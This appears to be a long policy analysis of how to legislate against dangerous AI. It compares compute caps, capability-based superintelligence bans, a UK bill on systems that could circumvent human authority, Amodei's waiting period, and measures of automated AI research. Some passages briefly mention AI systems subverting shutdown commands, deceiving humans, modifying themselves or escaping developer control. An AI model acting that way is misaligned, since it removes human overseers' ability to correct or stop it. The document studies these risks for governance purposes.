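| Distilled model | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Automated laboratory | 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed | Prohibited |

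The cap gets all five cases wrong, but these are hard cases, so the result doesn't show how often it would err overall. The same cap would stop a reckless company from training a general model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and no safeguards, and it would not restrict thousands of small, harmless projects.

### What a FLOP total leaves out

A compute threshold assigns the same level of risk to the reckless company's model and the careful company's model because their FLOP totals are equal. Hooker makes this comparison with two models that used equal compute, only one of which was trained to be safer.

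The rule of thumb for training compute shows why, because a token from a rainfall record adds as much to the total as a token from a paper on anthrax. The total also doesn't depend on the developer's purpose, or on whether ten engineers approve every change in the automated laboratory or nobody does.

Safety work can even push a developer slightly over the cap. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used for pre-training. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company that has used 9.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP then uses another 1% to teach its model to refuse dangerous requests. If the cap covers fine-tuning, the company has now broken the law by a small margin, and it would have stayed legal by skipping the safety training.

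The compute total also leaves out what people do with a finished model. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare careful drivers in large pickup trucks going down a narrow street at 10 miles an hour with inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. They argue that regulators should look at a model's training data and intended use, and they worry that strict compute thresholds could hold back climate modelling, materials science and public health. Their criticism applies to the climate model, but their alternative would do little to catch the automated laboratory, whose training data might look ordinary. They also rely mainly on voluntary disclosure and ratings, which a company planning something dangerous could decline.

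Heim and Koessler break the link between compute and risk into three steps. More compute tends to mean lower prediction error, lower error tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean more risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and chaining them weakens the overall link. For illustration, if each were 0.8 and their errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51, so compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The last step is probably the weakest, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

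Calero, who supports compute caps, concedes that compute differs from carbon. He writes that a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever someone emits it, whereas a FLOP at a frontier laboratory is not interchangeable with one at a start-up.

### Abilities added after training

A training cap also misses improvements that developers make after the main training run. They can have the model write out its reasoning step by step, choose the best of many answers, or use a search engine or other tools. These methods take more compute when the model runs but add little or nothing to the training total. Heim and Koessler cite 2023 estimates that improvements after the main run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On that basis, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

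In an example relevant to biological weapons, Hooker notes that some models can take in entire books along with a question, so a user could supply sensitive biological data that the developer had carefully kept out of training. She also asks how to count compute when several models work together. Three models of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each are legal under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but together they might outperform any single legal model. A rule that added their totals might prohibit an ordinary commercial product that passes a customer's request through a chain of models.

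A model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, despite its smaller training run. A cap set between the two models' training totals would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training if it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT releases.

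Most of the change came from post-training, which follows the main pre-training run. Developers used to put about a hundred times more compute into pre-training than into post-training. Around September 2024, they learned to make much better use of post-training by teaching models to reason through problems before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, and the new methods could bring a model that cost $20 million to pre-train to the same level with the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI says the tenfold figure is rough and based on limited data.

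The reversal may have been temporary. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was short of time and didn't yet know how to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. OpenAI has since begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, but there appears to be no public estimate of its training compute. Even if Epoch AI's forecast proves right, a legislature could not have known in 2024 that the next flagship model would need less compute than the last.

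### Counting the errors

The five projects show what kinds of error to expect, but a drafter also needs to know how many errors to expect. Suppose that in one year 40 projects exceed the cap. The drafter wanted to prohibit four of them, plus two others that stay below the cap.

> Targets among the projects caught = 4 ÷ 40 = 10%
>
> Targets caught = 4 ÷ (4 + 2) = 67%

Statisticians call the first figure precision and the second recall. The cap cancels nine harmless projects for every dangerous one and still misses a third of the dangerous ones. Overall accuracy is a nearly worthless measure here, because almost all of the country's AI projects are too small for any cap to affect. If there are 10,000 projects in all, a supporter could call the cap 99.6% accurate, since it gives the wrong result for only 38 of them.

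Moving the cap improves one figure at the expense of the other, as these invented counts show for the same six prohibited projects.

| Cap | Projects over it | Prohibited projects over it | Targets among those caught | Targets caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 400 | 5 | 1.25% | 83% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 40 | 4 | 10% | 67% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 | 1 | 25% | 17% |

A cap can be worthwhile even if its precision is poor. Suppose each harmless project is worth $200 million to society. Cancelling 36 of them costs $7.2 billion, or $1.8 billion for each dangerous project stopped. If each dangerous project had a 1% chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage, its expected harm would be $10 billion, and the cap would be well worth the cost. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected harm would be $1 billion, and the cap would cost more than it saved. People who disagree about caps often disagree about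 this probability, and a better definition of a FLOP won't resolve that disagreement.

A compute threshold that triggers a review rather than a ban selects the same projects as a cap, but wrongly selecting a harmless one costs much less. Suppose officials review all 40 projects for $1 million each, or $40 million in total, and allow the 36 harmless ones but recognise only three of the four dangerous ones. The cap stops one more dangerous project than the review does, at an additional cost of nearly $7.2 billion. That could still be worthwhile at the 1% figure, but if officials recognised all four, the extra spending would stop no more dangerous projects. The case for a cap is therefore strongest where reviewers can't reliably tell which projects are dangerous.

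### The 2024 debate and what has changed since

Researchers argued about most of this in 2024, while debating whether compute should trigger reporting and testing. Hooker thought the thresholds governments had written were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She wrote that governments had not justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

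She also collected cases of small models beating large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. These comparisons are weaker evidence against a compute threshold than they look, because they measure size in parameters. A model with a twentieth of the parameters uses as much training compute if its developer trains it on twenty times as much text.

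Her remedy was a threshold that moves automatically to cover the top few percent of each year's models, together with an index that combines several measures of risk. A moving threshold would avoid some of the problems of a fixed number, but it makes little sense as a cap, because a law that banned the top 5% of models every year would ban some even if all of them were harmless.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's critique lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but supported using it as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model, and a developer can't reduce it without making the model less capable if the algorithm stays fixed. They added that a compute threshold spares small firms, since they estimated that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million.

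They also argued that the cruder a measure is, the cheaper and less final the requirement attached to it should be, while better measures can support costlier and more definitive requirements. A cap violates this principle because it attaches an outright ban to a measure they call crude. They added that criminal law and tort law should not depend on compute thresholds at all.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* applied similar reasoning to what companies call "go/no-go decisions", such as whether to start a large training run. Regulators in other industries often make such decisions by setting a limit on the risk itself. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The paper recommended that AI companies work toward similar limits, but argued that estimates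 of AI risk were too unreliable to be the only basis for these decisions. In the meantime, it recommended relying mainly on capability thresholds, which require more safety measures once a model can do certain dangerous things, and using compute only to help identify which models to examine.

A capability threshold works better for releasing a model than for training one. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, so the threshold may come too late if the danger arises during training or inside the company. A compute cap is cruder but applies earlier, which gives someone who thinks the training run itself is the dangerous step a reason to accept it. The paper doesn't fully address that reason.

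Parts of the 2024 debate are now out of date. Hooker wrote that no model then in use met the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's executive order. GPT-4.5 has probably passed that threshold since, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in the GPT-4 era, defended thresholds partly by arguing that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Epoch AI found that this had stopped being true. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew far more.

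Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute is also out of date. They gave it partly because later stages used so little. Epoch AI cites one estimate that compute for the new reasoning methods was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that takes 1% as much compute as pre-training would equal it in eight months. Epoch AI didn't expect such growth to last much beyond a year, but a cap that excludes this training now misses a large amount of compute. Heim and Koessler had expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but GPT-5 is evidence that it can happen within a year or so.

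The main objections to compute caps still stand. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Hooker's conclusion and lists inference, distillation and fine-tuning that takes little compute as ways around a count of training compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* adds that new abilities in frontier models are likely to become widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. A cap on new training would not affect models people have already downloaded.

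### When every dangerous project needs the compute

Defenders of caps can accept all of these errors and still support the rule. A cap can work without separating dangerous projects from harmless ones if every dangerous project needs more compute than the cap allows. International nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Someone guarding a stock of plutonium can prevent a bomb by giving everyone less than that, without knowing who wants to build one. On this view, blocking the climate model is a drawback of the policy, like leaving a research reactor without fuel, but doesn't show that the policy has failed.

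A compute cap has several advantages over a rule that names the dangerous activity. Calero points out that experts disagree about what the catastrophic risk from AI is. Some fear a takeover by AI systems, others a gradual loss of human influence or a concentration of power. A legislature that had to define the danger first might argue for years, but it could pass a cap without an agreed definition. A cap also covers dangers nobody has thought of yet, provided they need large amounts of compute, and a company can't avoid it by describing its project differently.

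Defenders of compute caps also have an answer to GPT-5, whose final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Developers had used a lot of compute elsewhere to find the methods that made the final run smaller. Calero adds that some methods only work at scale, so researchers could not have discovered reasoning training with models as small as GPT-2. If he is right, a cap on R&D compute would slow the discoveries that let developers train capable models under a cap on individual runs.

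*Keep the Future Human* makes a limited version of the argument, conceding that a hard cap "might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems" but holding that a cap could probably prevent runaway superintelligence. The general case for governing AI through compute goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the longer paper that Heim and colleagues summarised. Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, was one of its 19 authors.

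The reply clearly fails for the distilled model. That project depends on a great deal of compute, but someone else used that compute to train the older model before the law took effect, so a cap on new training can't prevent it. The drafter would need a rule about who may have or copy the older model.

The reply is much less certain to hold for automated AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even if computing power stayed fixed. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, but each improvement is harder to find, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose doubling the research effort yields 1.2 doublings in software quality. Since the researchers are software, those gains raise the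 research effort by more than the original doubling, and progress accelerates. If doubling the effort yields only 0.8 doublings, each round adds less than the last and progress slows. Forethought judges from past data that acceleration is more likely.

Compute could still be a constraint, because a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments at once and training each new generation takes time. Forethought accepts that both would slow progress, but its research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds a good chance that compute shortages would not slow such an explosion until its late stages. Forethought labels the note as work with methods and conclusions it is less confident in, and no one has yet observed fully automated AI research to check it against.

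Even if Forethought is right, its argument is about a fixed amount of compute, and a laboratory's existing stock is already very large. A cap that only stopped a company from expanding would leave it in the situation Forethought describes. Forethought's conclusion would not automatically apply to a cap that took away nine-tenths of the company's R&D compute. A cap on single training runs would neither stop expansion nor take compute away, since the company could keep all its chips and use them for experiments.

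As the invented laboratory shows, whether a compute cap would stop automated research depends on how much compute that research needs. The laboratory's 5,000 copies run at a combined 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit on running speed and a tenth of the level at which he would require a report. About a thousand H100s could run them, even at a tenth of the chips' rated speed. If a group this small could design a better successor, only a rule as strict as the MIRI draft's, which requires anything above 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility, would cover it, and inspectors there would still have to recognise what the models were doing. If the job takes ten thousand times as many copies, Aguirre's limit would stop it whatever its purpose. A company with automated researchers could better estimate how much compute they need by halving the amount available for their experiments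 and measuring how much their progress slows.

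## Defining the prohibited activity

A law that prohibited the dangerous work itself could leave the weather agency alone and shut down the automated laboratory, while a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP does the reverse. But the legislature would have to define that work in terms that cover the laboratory and exclude ordinary AI research. Most of the difficulty would then shift from counting operations to deciding what the definition covers, and officials may still have to measure something difficult afterwards.

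By the end of 2026, the prohibited activity had been described in four ways: by what a system can do, by the threat it poses to human authority, by the process of AI building better AI, and by imminent harm.

### Defining the target by capability

The Sanders and Casar bill (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) would ban AI systems based on their abilities. The Standard reports that each chamber sent its version to a committee. Neither committee had acted by November, when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described the bill's contents. Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

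The definition changed in the three weeks between the announcement and the bill. On 3 September, the summary by Sanders and Casar covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill as introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Suppose officials test a model in 20 fields, and it equals people in 12, surpasses them in five and falls short in three. The model fits the September summary because it matches or exceeds people in 17 fields, but it falls outside the bill because it surpasses them in only five.

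Both versions also cover systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity or, in the bill, its destruction. A specialised system could therefore be illegal even if it is worse than people at most things.

The main test depends on which humans the model has to beat. A model might beat an average adult in 18 of the 20 fields but the leading specialist in four. Officials would also have to choose the fields, decide whether tax law counts as much as physics, and say how much help the model gets. A model with a search engine and an hour to work on each question will beat more people than the same model answering immediately. TechRadar points out that computers have outperformed people at certain specialised tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide how broad a range of improvements is unacceptable.

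The September summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. Without such a clause, a developer could release a model that falls just short of those abilities and let customers add them. But the clause requires the drafter to define "easily". A week of fine-tuning for $5,000 probably qualifies, but $5 million of further training by a specialist team is harder to classify.

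Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which would be a much milder use of the list than a ban. Read literally, the list covers a program that deceives humans by bluffing at poker and a coding assistant that modifies its own functions by editing its settings file. To keep these legal, a drafter would have to specify how serious each characteristic must be, and each addition would be another point to argue about in court.

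How the law treats a precursor matters as much as how it defines one. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office dated the same day as the first summary, listed systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those the bill would ban. Under the summary, the new agency would instead supervise the removal of such abilities. If a model resisted shutdown in a test, it would be illegal under the press release's description, whereas under the summary its developer would have to remove that ability.

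### Defining it by the threat to authority

The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage British security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This definition, quoted by Mondaq (2026), a site that publishes articles by law firms, makes no comparison with human performance. The non-profit ControlAI drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September. In a speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, Sobel compared such a system to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize critical infrastructure.

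This definition is closer to what many supporters of a ban fear. A model that outperforms every human chemist but obeys its operators would not necessarily meet the definition, while a system with narrower skills might if it could disable the police or the electricity regulator. The requirement of serious damage to national security excludes chatbots that only help people avoid parking fines.

It is hard to prove that a system meets the definition, because nobody can safely let it try to displace the British government and record the result. An official would have to infer the ability from smaller tests, such as whether the model can break into a simulated network or evade monitoring. Two experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the system could succeed against a real ministry, whose staff can disconnect equipment. The definition also leaves some doubt about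 who is to blame. A model that could help a hostile army knock out emergency services has the relevant capability in one sense, but the intention is the army's. The drafter should say whether the definition covers a tool used by people or only a system acting by itself.

The British bill would also require the government to monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could materially contribute to building superintelligence. Computing hardware is an obvious candidate, so a regulator might end up counting chips after all. The American bill uses the same word for a model's abilities, so a text that borrows from both would be clearer with a different word for one of the two ideas.

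More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government called it the wrong approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The bill's second reading was due on 13 November. Like most private members' bills, it would probably make little further progress without government backing, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

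### Defining it by process

A legislature that fears recursive self-improvement can regulate the steps by which one model helps build the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" as one of five principles for legislation on the most advanced AI, though he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

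The speed limit would require a company that has trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the period over time. Amodei said that even a limited delay would stop a new model from immediately working on its successor. Under the trial, work on security and alignment (getting a model to behave in line with human intentions) can begin as soon as the company approves a model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

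The effect of a wait depends on how long each generation takes to build. If a company needs *T* days to build a successor and then has to wait *W* days, it can complete 365 ÷ (*T* + *W*) generations a year.

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

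A 90-day wait halves the pace of a company that takes 90 days per generation and cuts the pace of one that takes ten days by 90%. The wait therefore slows development most in the situation its author worries about, where AI researchers have made the cycle very short. The table somewhat overstates the slowdown, because the company could keep using its older model for research during the wait.

The phrase "much more capable" creates a way round the rule. Suppose capability fits on a single scale and the wait applies only to models that improve on the last one by at least 20%. A company could release fifteen models in a row, each 5% better than the one before, and double its models' capability without ever waiting. A drafter can prevent this by fixing the point of comparison:

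> A model is much more capable if, on the agency's tests, it outscores the last model that completed a waiting period by more than the margin the agency has set.

Amodei would also stop companies from training or deploying models that reach "certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Diario TI reports that he prefers this to compute caps and would have a qualified agency set the thresholds, but proposes no values for them in his essay. The proposal builds on an idea in a framework that Anthropic published in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework applied to developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a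 year on AI research. Anthropic expected to switch from compute to capability thresholds later, because dangerous models would probably need less compute over time.

Unlike the superintelligence ban, this threshold depends on safeguards as well as abilities, so it would treat a careful company differently from a reckless one. The agency would have to measure both safeguards and abilities. It could find that a model is twice as good at designing viruses as the last one, but there is no obvious way to tell whether its safeguards are also twice as good.

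### Defining it by imminent harm

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October sets a much higher threshold. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if there were an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

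Under the draft, an independent evaluator who found such a threat would have 72 hours to inform the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other agency could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

These numbers are less definite than a FLOP count because they measure a future event. An evaluator might think a model has a 2% chance of enabling a $100 billion cyberattack next year. The expected damage is $2 billion, twice the trigger, yet a judge could reasonably find that a 2% chance over a year is not an imminent threat. The drafter therefore needs to state a probability and a period as well as an amount of damage.

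The imminence requirement also limits the bill to the last stage before a disaster. A company could automate its whole research programme without creating an imminent threat at any moment, even if each generation made a later loss of control more likely. The draft therefore gives the government a narrow emergency power, narrower than the one Amodei described a month later, when he wanted regulators to be able to stop training once a model passed a capability threshold with inadequate safeguards. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI said that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive writes in his essays.

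### The five projects under two definitions

The bill's definition of superintelligence and Amodei's waiting period lead to different mistakes when applied to the five invented projects. The table leaves out the bill's temporary compute cap and the other four principles in Amodei's essay.

| Project | What the drafter wants | Ban on superintelligence | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful general model | Allowed, if its safeguards are adequate | Depends on the tests chosen | Allowed, with a wait before it helps build successors |
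| Climate model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Safety experiment | Allowed, with tight security | Depends on the tests chosen | Allowed, with no security requirement |
| Distilled model | Prohibited | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Automated laboratory | Prohibited | Depends on the tests and the precursor clause | Allowed, because its model is a year old |

Neither definition covers the climate model, which is a clear improvement on the cap. It is unclear whether the ban covers the careful general model, but if that model did outperform people in most fields, the ban would apply regardless of its developer's safeguards. The safety experiment has the same problem, because a model with no knowledge of pathogens can still outperform people at nearly everything else.

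The start-up's distilled model, which can plan attacks on power grids but may be mediocre at many other tasks, shows a gap in the ban. The precursor list, as Roll Call gives it, mentions nuclear, chemical and biological weapons but not attacks on infrastructure. A legislature could add those attacks, but it would probably need to keep adding items as researchers discovered new dangers. The waiting period doesn't apply to the start-up either, because Amodei would restrict the law to frontier companies.

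The waiting period ought to fit the automated laboratory best, yet the company may start work immediately because it trained its model last year and any wait ended long ago. If the model's first successor were much more capable, it would trigger a new wait, and the laboratory would then continue more slowly. The waiting period is a speed limit, as Amodei says, so a drafter who wants to prohibit fully automated AI development needs a separate clause.

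### Token reviewers and "safety work"

The sample clause given earlier would forbid anyone to operate an AI system that develops a more capable successor "without human involvement". The company that owns the automated laboratory could comply by hiring one person to press an approval button. To prevent this, the clause could describe the involvement it requires:

> A named employee shall review each change to the successor's training before it takes effect, and shall have the time, information and authority to reject it.

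If a proper review takes ten minutes, one reviewer can check 48 changes in an eight-hour day. If each of the laboratory's 5,000 copies proposes one change a day, the company would need about 104 reviewers, and an inspector who found only three would have good evidence of a breach. But this version could also prohibit work that is already normal. Anthropic has about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, a Greek report that draws on the Washington Post. If each agent made one change a day that affected training, the company would need 625 reviewers. A better clause might require review only of important changes, but someone would have to define "important".

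The same report describes the best available attempt to measure how much of AI research is automated. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, showed that Claude "leads" about 26% of the company's work on developing new models, up from roughly zero in February. Claude leads when it carries out a complex task from start to finish on a simple instruction, while people supervise and give general direction. Anthropic said that Claude never worked fully autonomously.

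By Anthropic's account, a law against AI development "without human involvement" would therefore not apply to any of this work. A law against AI "leading" its own development might apply to a quarter of the same work.

The 26% also depends on who rates the tasks. Anthropic had a version of Claude apply a grading system that an outside AI company had developed, and people then checked the results. Suppose the checked ratings were still wrong for one in ten of the tasks that should count and one in ten of those that shouldn't. If the true share is *p*, the measured share would be 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.26 gives a true share of 20%. If a statute set the limit at 25%, the measured share would exceed it even though the true share did not.

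The measured share depends even more on whether the unit is tasks or hours. If Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, it leads 3% of the hours when its tasks take one hour each and the others take ten, and 78% when those lengths are reversed. An average over a whole company could also hide the activity the law is meant to stop, since a laboratory might run one fully automated project among a hundred ordinary ones and report a share of 1%.

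The index has no legal consequences, so Anthropic has little reason to understate Claude's role, but it would have a reason if crossing a limit led to penalties. Outside measurement is possible but still approximate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers thought that help from AI was much of the reason. Diario TI adds that Anthropic withheld much of the supporting evidence for commercial reasons. Officials can learn from such a result that automation is speeding up research, but not whether a particular project has crossed a legal line.

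Companies could abuse the exemption for safety work in a different way. Research on making a model follow instructions reliably is safety work, but it also makes the model a better product and research assistant. Finding bugs in a training cluster improves security and may also speed up training. During a 90-day wait, a company could assign its new model to projects like these, call them safety research, and use the results to build the next model.

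Compute figures could help to detect this. Reporter.gr says that Anthropic recently directed about 6% of its R&D compute to safety. If a company normally used 6% and reported 40% during every waiting period, an official would have reason to ask what the extra compute was doing. A real burst of safety testing after a new model would look similar, however, and it is what the exemption is for. A stricter clause could focus on where the results go:

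> During the waiting period, a developer may use a model for safety work but may not use the results to make another frontier model more capable.

This would make relabelling less profitable. It might also delay a useful safety method, if the method happened to make models more capable too.

### Rules fixed in advance and standards applied afterwards

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, as with a speed limit, while much of a standard's content is set afterwards, as when a court decides whether someone's driving was dangerous. This distinction is separate from complexity, since a tax code can be extremely complicated and still consist mostly of rules.

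On this account, a compute cap is a rule, and a ban on "dangerous AI development" would be a standard. Amodei's proposal contains both. Its 90-day wait is a rule, but the phrase "much more capable" is a standard until an agency attaches a number to it.

Kaplow argued that rules cost more to write, because officials have to investigate the subject in advance, while standards cost more to apply, because people have to work out what they mean and courts have to settle each case. Which is cheaper therefore depends on how often the law will apply. Suppose a detailed rule on AI capabilities costs $21 million to write and $100,000 to apply to each model, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $1.1 million per model in lawyers and expert witnesses. The two cost the same at 20 models, and the rule is cheaper above that number.

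Five frontier companies each releasing two models a year would release 20 models in two years. If the rule went out of date after one year, officials would have spent $22 million applying it to ten models, compared with $12 million under the standard. Fast technical change, the small number of developers and their ability to afford legal advice all favour a standard. Legal advice matters because people who can't predict how a standard will apply to them may ignore it or become too cautious.

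The main argument against relying on a standard here is that courts decide what it requires only after the conduct has occurred. Ordinarily, the judgment on an early mistake guides everyone else, and over time the standard becomes more like a rule. But if the first serious breach could produce a system that nobody can control, that judgment may come too late to help. This is a reason to have somebody decide whether a project is allowed before it begins, which is also possible under a standard.

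### When a criminal offence is too vague

Uncertainty is a greater problem when the penalty is prison, as it can be under the Sanders and Casar bill. American courts may strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors free to choose whom to charge. This void-for-vagueness doctrine comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process.

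In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause in a law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for violent crimes. The clause covered crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". To apply it, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, such as possessing a sawn-off shotgun, and estimate its risk. The Court said it did not doubt laws that apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did.

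That distinction matters for a ban on superintelligence. If a model is finished and officials have tested it, a jury would apply a loose description to a real thing, as it does with dangerous driving. If the model is only halfway through training, the jury would have to imagine the finished model and decide whether it would have beaten humans in most fields. The second case looks closer to the one the Court rejected, although no court has considered such a ban.

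Requiring proof of the defendant's state of mind can help. The Standard reports that the bill's prison terms apply to people who act recklessly, which in American criminal law generally means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An engineer who did not know that a model might cross the line would have a defence. But if nobody can say where the line is, prosecutors will struggle to prove that the engineer knew of the risk, and the requirement may protect reckless developers as well as careful ones.

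### Making a standard more certain

Drafters who want a flexible standard can give developers ways to find out what it means before they act. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a town's licensing rule for shops that sold items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court said it applies a less strict vagueness test to business regulation, partly because companies can be expected to read the law in advance and may be able to ask officials what it means. This reasoning applies well to frontier AI developers. However, the town's penalties were fines, and the Court is stricter when a defendant faces prison.

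The simplest aid is published guidance. An agency could list the 20 fields, name the tests and the human comparison group, and describe projects that are clearly legal. A developer that followed the guidance would know whether its work was legal, and the agency could replace a test once models had learned to pass it without the underlying ability. The Standard notes that the House bill already gives the proposed secretary the similar task of adjusting its 10²⁵ compute threshold every year.

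Who writes the tests also matters. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, point out that prominent AI companies have largely defined the existing risk thresholds, and argue that government, academia and civil society should determine them instead. Anthropic's history shows how a company's definitions can loosen. In 2023, it promised to define each level of its safety framework, including the tests that would give warning of that level, before reaching the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model under its third level of protection without having published the detailed warning tests for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original promise and that its policy did contain capability thresholds for the fourth level. A company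 couldn't revise an agency's regulation this way.

Guidance has its own weakness because companies may follow its wording and ignore its purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate policy of its own. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that criteria based on a model's features may quickly go out of date and may be difficult for a regulator to update. Modern AI systems often combine several models with other software, so it can also be unclear which model to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the law cover large AI developers as companies. That reduces the need to define a dangerous model, but the start-up with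 the distilled model would probably be too small to be covered.

Prior approval gives developers the most certainty. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, once the temporary pause ends, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call says the company would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before release. A company planning the automated laboratory would describe it to the department, which would approve or reject it. The standard would still be vague, but the company would not have to guess how it applied.

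This changes what a prosecutor has to prove. If the law punishes building superintelligence, the prosecutor has to prove what the system can do. If it punishes building an advanced system without approval, the prosecutor has to show only that the system was covered and that the developer had no approval. The House bill covers systems based on their training compute, which is much easier to prove than superhuman ability, but this would exclude the distilled model and any other system trained with less compute than the threshold.

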